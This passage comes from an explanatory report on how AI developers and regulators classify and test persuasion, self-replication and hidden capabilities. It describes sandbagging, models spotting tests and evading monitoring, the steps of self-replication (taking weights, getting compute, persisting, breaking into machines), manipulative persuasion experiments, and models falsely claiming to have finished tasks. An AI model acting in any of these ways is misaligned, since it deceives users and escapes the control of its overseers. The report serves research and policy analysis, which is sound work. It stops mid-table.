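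Google has a threshold for manipulation, although it labels the threshold exploratory and calls research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent". A model reaches the threshold if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. It must also be reasonable to expect severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Testers could check the first part by choosing a context and recording what people believe and do before and after talking to the model. Whether those changes would lead to severe harm is a matter of judgement, and Google gives no figure for it.

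Google also thinks that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI relied on similar considerations when it left persuasion to usage rules and society-wide solutions, while Google used them more narrowly, to decide how heavily to guard the model's weights against theft. It recommends "Security level 2+", based on a scale from the research organisation RAND, and argues that measures which would greatly slow innovation are not justified. If a model reaches the threshold, Google also has to write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it outside the company.

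Meta lists persuasion only where it is used to take people's money. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 successor to the framework OpenAI borrowed from, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The cybersecurity category includes long-running fraud, extortion and scams on a scale that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. Meta's scenario includes "pig butchering", in which a criminal befriends a victim over weeks before taking their savings.

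Meta gives two examples of abilities that would make such fraud possible, moving money past anti-laundering controls and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts. It mentions grooming victims in its scenario but gives no example of a persuasive skill to measure. That may be sensible, since a gang with a mediocre script and unlimited accounts could do more damage than a skilled persuader with a single account. Meta has no equivalent category for political influence. Its other safety processes cover harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy.

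### Hidden capabilities under other names

Of the four companies, only OpenAI gives sandbagging a category of its own. The other three cover parts of the problem under broader headings.

Google's heading, "stealth and situational awareness", is a "Tracked Capability Level", a tier that Google introduced in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe. (The name is confusingly close to OpenAI's Tracked Category.) Situational awareness here means a model's ability to discover and use details of the setting it is running in, and stealth means its ability to get round basic oversight. A model reaches the level when, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model that sandbags selectively needs much the same skills, because it has to recognise a test and hide what it is doing from the testers.

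Once a model reaches this level, Google reviews the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff using the model for sensitive work, and may add monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This is a weak point because Google would have to infer those propensities partly from the model's behavior, and a model with good situational awareness may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed.

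Meta comes closest to listing the problem directly. It treats two losses as catastrophic outcomes: losing its ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing its ability to monitor a model in operation. In one scenario for the first, performance in tests "consistently fails to predict deployment behavior" because the model can recognize when it is being evaluated and selectively adapt to tests.

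Meta tests for these abilities in two stages. First, testers try to draw out the behaviour and see whether the model can perform substantially differently on the target tests than on control tests. If it can, they move on to more realistic tasks, in which the model has to identify the test environment, adapt its performance and avoid detection with high consistency. Meta also looks at propensities. Its example of acceptable results is a score of at least 40% on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and at most 50% on a test for misaligned behaviour.

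Meta's approach avoids the problem that sandbagging poses for OpenAI's harm-based criteria. Meta reasoned that many ways of losing control involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, so it could watch those mechanisms without predicting every disaster. The argument has a gap, though, because Meta's criteria require a causal path to a catastrophe, and Meta only assumes, in a footnote, that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once an AI system stopped performing as intended.

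Anthropic addresses the problem within its third threshold, where it warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It gives this as a reason it can't guarantee that it will always meet its own recommended standard.

In an ordinary capability test, a model crosses the threshold when it succeeds. At Google's level for stealth and Meta's second stage, a model can also cross if the company cannot rule the ability out. This handles the lower-bound problem better, because a low score no longer clears the model by default. But if no test can rule out concealment, every sufficiently capable model crosses, and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

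### What European and Californian rules name

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition does not require deaths or financial losses, so it covers political damage that OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out.

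The Code mentions self-replication and deception among the possible sources of loss of control. The European scheme therefore covers both self-replication and sandbagging, though as contributors to a larger risk.

California took a narrower approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI. The law requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The advocacy group ARI welcomed the openness but argued, in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), that transparency alone is not enough. A catastrophic risk under the law is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

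- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Persuasion is not on California's list. Fraud that a model committed on its own initiative might qualify, since the law counts theft by false pretences, but fraud by a person using a model as a writing tool would not. Even the model's own fraud would have to do $1 billion of damage in one incident, and fraud usually consists of many small losses. Self-replication is covered more clearly, because a model that copied itself out of a company would be evading its developer's control, which is on the list, though it would still have to contribute to harm on the required scale.

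### OpenAI's second list

OpenAI wrote its second list, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. It uses the European Code's four categories and California's threshold for harm, which is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, so the newer threshold is at least 20 times lower for deaths and at least 100 times lower for money. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own approach.

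A lower threshold would not have been enough to return persuasion to the list. Manipulation rarely kills 50 people in a single incident, and OpenAI describes the category in terms of influence operations, election interference and damage to democratic processes. These harms come from the European part of the document.

The new entry commits OpenAI to very little testing. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no risk tiers for it. It estimates the probability and severity of harm in the other three categories, but not yet for manipulation. It also argues, much as it did in April 2025, that companies can best deal with many of these risks by monitoring how people use a model after release instead of evaluating it beforehand.

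Loss of control does have tiers, which rise with a model's autonomy and its skill at deception:

- At Tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. It deceives only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to, and may subtly underperform when instructed.
- At Tier 2, it matches a human expert on long, complex work, and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
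- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

Two of OpenAI's Research Categories, sandbagging and self-replication, reappear here in some form. Underperforming when told to is a simple kind of sandbagging. One Tier 3 example is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This covers much of what self-replication would involve, although OpenAI does not use that word in its tiers. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement.

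The tiers would be awkward to apply because each one combines a level of autonomy with a level of deception, and OpenAI gives no rule for a model that works like an expert but is bad at deception. Tier 2 is also hard to test, because ordinary evaluations will not identify a model that reliably evades detection by them. Testers have to ask the model to hide something, or reward it for doing so, and check whether they can find it. They can measure concealment this way only if the model cooperates.

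### Why the lists differ

The table gives each list's name for the three capabilities and the status it assigns them.

| List | Persuasion | Self-replication | Hidden capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Removed; left to usage rules | Research Category | "Sandbagging"; Research Category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "Harmful manipulation"; exploratory, no tiers | Not named; partly covered by loss of control, Tier 3 | Within loss of control; exploratory tiers |
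| Anthropic (July 2026) | Not listed | Not listed | Within "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings"; threshold |
| Google (April 2026) | "Harmful manipulation"; exploratory threshold | Not listed | "Stealth and situational awareness"; lower-tier threshold |
| Meta (April 2026) | Not listed; large-scale scams count as cybersecurity | "Autonomous replication"; emerging scenario | "Evaluation awareness"; within loss of control |
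| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | "Harmful manipulation"; named systemic risk | Possible source of loss of control | Deception is a possible source of loss of control |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Not named | Not named; could count as evading control | Not named; could count as evading control |

Anthropic and OpenAI treated self-replication differently because they disagreed about how early to act, even though they set similar bars for severity. In 2023 Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI adopted almost exactly those figures in 2025. Anthropic made early signs of self-replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, while OpenAI made self-replication a subject for research. An early-warning threshold is triggered by skills that are not yet dangerous in themselves, and Anthropic dropped its threshold when it decided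 that those skills did not justify the safeguards.

How easily a capability can be measured affects how developers classify it more than whether they list it at all. Anthropic thought persuasion was too poorly understood to include, while Google held much the same view but included it as exploratory. Meta keeps autonomous replication among its "emerging" outcomes because the methods for evaluating them are too immature, and OpenAI's Research Categories serve a similar purpose. Anthropic was open about this kind of selection from the start, choosing in 2023 to concentrate on the catastrophes it thought likely to come first and for which it expected "to be able to design reasonable assessments".

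Legal requirements best explain why OpenAI tracks manipulation again, since the company says it wrote its newer framework to meet them. They may also have influenced Google, which added manipulation to its list two months after the EU published its Code, though Google does not give that as its reason. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025 and has no manipulation category. These cases fit the explanation, but three companies are too few to confirm it.

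Anthropic lists different risks in different documents, depending on the document's purpose. Cyberattacks are not among the four thresholds in its own policy, but they are in the compliance framework it published for California, along with CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic has also proposed new legislation in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four risks as biological weapons, the large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. Manipulation is on none of these lists, and California does not require Anthropic to include it.

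Listing a risk also commits companies to less than it once did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. Until April 2026, Meta's policy was to stop developing a model that reached its critical level. Meta can now continue if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI's entry on manipulation is weaker still because it has no tiers, so no score would require OpenAI to hold a model back.

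## Persuasion: experiments with human participants

Researchers test how persuasive an AI model is by comparing people's opinions before and after they see its arguments, much as psychologists have long tested posters and speeches. Three research projects published in 2025 and 2026 did this with about 94,000 participants in total.

### The standard experiment

The designs vary, but most follow the same steps:

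1. Recruit. Researchers advertise on a site such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in surveys. Volunteers give their consent, and a short screening task filters out people who aren't paying attention.
2. Measure. Each volunteer rates their agreement with a statement, often a political proposal, from 0 to 100.
3. Assign. A computer decides at random who will talk to a model that argues for the statement and who will join a control group. The control group might chat with a model about something unrelated or read a fixed text.
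4. Measure again, using the same questions.
5. Debrief. The researchers explain what the study was for and correct anything untrue that they told the volunteers.

Suppose 200 people rate the statement that bus travel should be free, and both groups start with an average of 50. Afterwards the AI group averages 61 and the control group 52. The effect of the AI is

$$(61 - 50) - (52 - 50) = 9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

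Opinions in the control group moved two points without any persuasion, so those two points have to be subtracted from the total. An effect of nine points could mean that everyone moved nine points, or that nine people in a hundred went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the others did not move, so it does not necessarily mean that 9% of people changed sides.

Chance also affects the result. If individual changes typically vary by about 20 points, the true effect in this example could plausibly be from about 3.5 to 14.5 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the range would shrink to about 7 to 11 points, which is why serious studies recruit thousands of people.

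### OpenAI's comparisons with Reddit users

While persuasion was still on its main list, OpenAI used a simpler test that did not require anyone to change their mind. It drew on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the company collected old posts and the persuasive replies that people had written to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters scored the replies for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these ratings, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini did so roughly 80–90% of the time, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It saw no clear superhuman performance, which it placed well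 above the 95th percentile, and graded o3-mini "medium".

The test was cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone. But the raters judged whether an argument looked persuasive, which is only a proxy for whether it persuades. The percentile is also a poor measure of the size of any advantage. If every human reply scored 3, the models would be at the 100th percentile whether their replies all scored 4 or all scored 5.

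Another of OpenAI's tests used no human participants. One model played a con artist, and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. A version of o3-mini without safety measures got a payment in 79% of the conversations but only 9% of the available money. It looks much better at swindling by the first measure than by the second.

### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether people changed their minds. Their three experiments, later published in *Science*, involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The lead author and several co-authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although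 participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group, while the version from August 2024 moved them by 8.6. The two were thought to be the same size, so the researchers attributed the difference to changes in OpenAI's later training. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power to build a model would add only 1.6 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

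In these experiments, using personal information to tailor arguments to each individual added less than half a point on average, though many people have worried that AI will persuade this way. The most effective of eight strategies was telling the model to supply facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

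Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but the figure for the March version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on information. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims it made would be inaccurate.

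### AI against skilled persuaders

Those results show that models can change minds, but not whether they do it better than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in four experiments. Across 18,978 text conversations, humans or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell these people whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

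| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily have been chance.

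The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A "superhuman" score in a text chat may therefore not carry over to conversations on a doorstep or by telephone, where an AI can't deliver 300 words in a second.

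In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity brought in an extra 6.6 pence per person, and the AI brought in an extra 21.3 pence.

### Google's test for manipulation

Neither project by Hackenburg's teams was about manipulation in particular, since people can also be persuaded legitimately, with sound evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They separated a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) from its efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it). They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and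 health.

About a third of the participants read a set of one-sided cards. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky investment. In half of these conversations, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had the same kind of goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information.

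The team then gave participants a chance to act. In the finance study, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or the local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. In the other studies, they could give up some of their bonus to support a campaign group or try a food supplement. The funds, groups and supplements were fictitious. At the end, participants watched a video explaining this and had to take a quiz on it.

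To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model search the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two sets of instructions often led to similar success in changing minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while vilifying other groups and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more. These associations are tentative because the researchers examined many correlations without adjusting for how many they tested.

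A company that only counted manipulative replies would therefore learn how its model behaves but not how much it affects people. The efficacy score, however, counts every change of mind, even those caused by honest argument. Some of the effect may also come simply from having a conversation, since the control group had none and talking to a model persuades people more than reading its text does.

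Results in one setting did not reliably predict results in another. The model did best in finance and worst in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. The health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. To test a model properly, a developer might have to repeat the study for each subject and region where people will use it.

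### Why persuasion is easier to test safely

Persuasion is well suited to testing because researchers already know how to run the experiments and can compare a model's performance with a human's. The results are also fairly consistent. The best model in the 2025 study moved British volunteers by about 12 points, and the models in the 2026 study moved them by about 13, although the issues and some of the models were different.

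Researchers can also reasonably ask people to take part. A volunteer whose support for free bus travel rises by ten points has lost very little and may hear the opposite case the next day. If a conversation goes badly, the researchers can end it. The volunteer does not go on to persuade thousands of others, whereas a model that copied itself out of a laboratory could keep going after the test had ended.

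But the experiments can do some harm. In the 2025 study, the models made nearly 90,000 inaccurate claims to volunteers, about 19% of the 466,769 that were checked. People seem to be bad at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied. Debriefing may help, but a quiz like Google's checks whether people understood the explanation, not whether their opinions returned to what they were before.

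An experiment's records are a more serious worry because they show which arguments worked. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations from their first experiment to train a model that predicted which reply would be most persuasive. With the predictor's help, the effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop rose from about six points to about nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Under the UK AI Security Institute's policy, all but 24 example transcripts from the 2026 study were kept private, partly because outsiders could use the transcripts to train persuasive models. Google's team, by contrast, published its test materials and hopes to release its data.

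So a persuasion test can spread some harm, though researchers can do a lot to prevent it by keeping the transcripts to themselves.

### What the experiments leave out

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but people can talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects build up. Even a brief effect could affect a vote if the conversation takes place the night before an election.

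None of the three projects measured votes. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is real behaviour, but it costs very little. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which a conversation's effect on attitudes was unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and conversations full of information did less to move people to political action. A 12-point shift on a survey may therefore be weak evidence of who will vote, or for whom.

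How many people a chatbot would reach is even harder to study. Suppose one adult in a hundred would hold a long political conversation with a campaign's chatbot. An effect of 12.9 points on those people averages out at 0.13 points across the population, and at about 0.02 points some months later. The experiments measure the effect, but they can't show how many people would take part unpaid, because they pay all their participants. The typical conversation in the 2026 attitude studies lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time for a campaign to hold a stranger's attention. Reach is less of an obstacle for the companies that run popular chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to those chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

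For now, experiments can easily test only mild persuasion, and they leave out the worst cases for ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they looked for small changes as a sign of larger risks. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the announcement of Google's study, says the company is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

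### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

These gaps give some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring over testing in its May 2026 governance framework. OpenAI wrote in one passage that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, "are best addressed" through monitoring, and in another only that they "may be". An influence operation needs accounts, money and an audience as well as convincing text. A company watching its own service might notice hundreds of accounts producing the same political message, which no experiment with volunteers would reveal.

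Google, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk, decided to test for it anyway. Akbulut and colleagues argue that, before release, a developer can reliably observe what a model does in conversation. They also consider manipulation wrong even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass a person's ability to reason. On that view, a developer has a reason to count manipulative replies whether or not the experiments predict effects on elections. King warns that the results "do not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

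The two companies are partly concerned with different dangers. OpenAI's example is people using a model to run a campaign. Google's study covers a model manipulating the person it is talking to, and excludes the use of AI to write propaganda for others. Monitoring works better against campaigns than against this kind of manipulation, because a private conversation that slowly misleads one person may not look unusual.

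Monitoring has other limits. A developer can monitor its own service but not copies of an open model on other people's computers, and it can see what a model wrote but usually not whether the reader believed it. Between August 2024 and March 2025, GPT-4o became 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison, and the accurate share of its claims fell by 12.5 points. Monitoring would probably have missed this change, but an experiment with a few thousand volunteers could have found it before release. OpenAI is probably right that tests can't show how much damage a campaign would do, but that is a weak reason not to test whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

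### The Zurich experiment

The volunteers in these studies knew they were taking part in research. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft paper, a group at the University of Zurich argued that paid volunteers who know somebody is watching may not behave as they would in ordinary life. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the group used AI accounts to argue with unsuspecting members of ChangeMyView, the forum whose old posts OpenAI had used.

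The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. In the first, the AI was given only the post. In the second, it was also given the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as inferred by another model from what they had written on Reddit. In the third, the AI had been trained on replies that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post and chose one, which a researcher checked for harmful content.

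The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those in the forum's style 9%. Ordinary human replies earned one about 3% of the time. The comparison with human replies is weaker than this large gap suggests, because the researchers did not assign posts at random to human or AI replies, and took the human figure from comments that members had chosen to write. They also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they replied to, because the others had since disappeared from the forum.

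The AI accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the forum moderators' announcement in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Users may therefore have awarded some of the deltas as much for an invented life story as for an argument. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

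The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025. The university's ethics committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and the moderators complained to the university that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it.

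Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people. Losing that trust harms everyone who uses the forum, including people who never read one of the AI's comments, and a debriefing can't easily restore it.

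The university formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal and saw no good reason to suppress the findings. It told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but could not legally enforce them (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. A university spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before any experiment began.

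The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. But the Zurich team wanted to study people whose own opinions were being challenged, and OpenAI's raters were not in that position. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, though they would have refused this experiment.

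## Self-replication: tests in closed environments

To test self-replication directly, researchers would release a model onto the open internet, tell it to copy itself, and count the copies a month later. Nobody could run that test responsibly, because the owners of the machines the model reached would not have agreed to take part, and the researchers could not limit how far it spread.

If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two months. If defenders then deleted 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 would grow back to a million in about 20 days. A real replicator would slow down as it ran out of suitable machines, and it might well fail on its first day, but the researchers would be running the test because they didn't know whether it would spread.

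Researchers therefore either test the tasks involved in replication separately or run an easier version of the whole process on their own machines.

### Testing the parts

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, tested the separate tasks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They worked backwards from a successful replication to everything it would require, much as engineers work backwards from a plane crash to the parts that must have failed. They arrived at four abilities:

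- Obtaining weights. The model gets a copy of its own weights out of the place where its developer keeps them.
- Replicating onto compute. It sets up a working copy on a new machine.
- Obtaining resources. It gets the money or computing power to run more copies.
- Persistence. It keeps its access to those machines and stays out of human control for long periods.

The paper's abstract lists 86 tasks in 20 families, and five models. The text of AISI's *RepliBench* blog post gives 65 tasks and seven models, though its diagram also shows 86 tasks. All the tasks ran in a sandbox, with imitations of outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors where possible. In one task, the model must sign up for a cloud account and pass simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it must set up copies of itself across a network of machines, and the testers check whether a copy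 can do the same.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and it is a generous measure. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10} > 0.5 \quad \text{whenever} \quad p > 0.067.$$

A model can therefore score above 50% on a task it completes only one time in 15. Scoring this way is reasonable for an early warning, since a real replicator could also try again, but the result doesn't mean Claude could reliably do three-quarters of the job.

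The models did well on tasks with clearly laid out steps, such as renting a suitable computer. They struggled to set up copies that would keep running, to get weights past realistic security, and to fool the identity checks that banks use. AISI concluded that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but that success on every task would not prove that it can.

The reassuring half of that conclusion depends on the route to replication that AISI had in mind. A model that takes over other people's machines doesn't have to pay for them, so it may never have to pass a bank's identity check. An open model doesn't have to steal its weights, because anyone can download them. Failing some of the hardest tasks in RepliBench would therefore not stop an open model from replicating on machines it had taken over.

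Some of the failures also had little to do with ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or noticed that their surroundings were simulated and refused to go on. Because of these runs, the scores understate what the models could do.

### From the parts to the whole

A replicator has to complete its steps one after another. If a model has a 90% chance at each of four steps, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is

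$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66,$$

or about 66%. With ten such steps it would be 35%.

The steps in a real task are not independent, so four scores of 90% show only that the chance of completing all four is between 60% and 90%. It is 90% if the failures all occur in the same runs, and 60% if no run has more than one failure. With four scores of 50%, the overall rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%, so middling scores on individual steps are almost useless for predicting it.

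Even these ranges rest on the assumption, often untrue, that a model does as well on a step in the middle of a long job as it does when testers set up the step for it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, tested whether models could break into a prepared machine and install a working copy of a model there. One open model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, gained full control of the machine in 81% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13%.

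A larger Qwen model's success rate fell most at the handover between two agents. Air and colleagues had one agent break in and another do the copying, because a single agent would have run out of working memory. The model gained full control in 64% of runs, but the copying agent found the files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. A benchmark that starts every task afresh has no handovers, and a model is much less likely to run out of memory on a single short task.

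Anthropic's researchers ran into the same problem. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models with up to 30 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. These small models could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Component scores can also make replication look harder than it is. The number of copies grows if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. A copy that makes 20 attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, produces an average of 1.2 new copies. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reported this kind of resilience in an isolated network, where single attempts often failed but the existing copies kept making new ones.

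Later attempts may also succeed more often than earlier ones. When Zhou and Freeman let small models leave notes for their successors, the success rate for setting up a model on a new machine rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. A model may even skip a step that the testers thought was necessary. In one set of Palisade's runs, 79% of attempts reached an early milestone and 94% reached a later one, because the agents found a route that bypassed the first.

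### Copying with permission

The alternative is to test the whole process at once. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether a model could make a complete working copy of itself on a machine it was allowed to use. They put the original and the destination in separate compartments on a single server. For ethical reasons, they built an imitation of a cloud company's sign-in service. They gave each model the login details for this imitation, told it to replicate itself, and left it alone for 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and responded to a greeting.

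Of 32 systems, 11 replicated themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two each succeeded seven times, and one that could run on a mid-range home computer succeeded three times. Models that were better at other tasks also tended to be better at self-replication.

Ten trials give only a rough idea of a model's ability. Seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A system that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so one or two of the 21 that failed may have had some ability. Small changes to the set-up may also matter. An earlier Fudan paper reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two models. The model that scored 90% was among the 32 in the later study, where no system did better than 70%. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* noted some statistical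 gaps in the earlier paper.

Pan and colleagues presented their results as a challenge to OpenAI and Google. Both companies had tested stronger models on separate replication tasks, found that they could do only a few, and judged the risk low. Weaker models doing the whole job would be surprising if stronger ones could do only a few of the parts. The Fudan team explained the discrepancy by saying that the companies had not got the best performance out of their models. The team's own supporting software made the model review what it had learned and plan three steps ahead before each action.

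That may be part of the answer, but the Fudan task was also easier. The model received a login and a machine with room for its copy, so it did not have to find a victim, break in or earn money. The study is good evidence that fairly ordinary systems can copy and restart a model. It overstates how well they could spread, because it did not test whether they could get into a machine without the owner's permission.

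### Breaking in first

Palisade's study added that step. In most runs, Air and colleagues connected two compartments on a server, one holding the attacking model and the other the target machine. They planted a single, easy weakness in the target and gave it no defences. They then instructed the model to break in and set up a working copy, without telling it what the weakness was.

The best-known result is the rise from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These figures leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. Excluding them makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it changes the figures a lot for some models, as the last column shows.

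| Model | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
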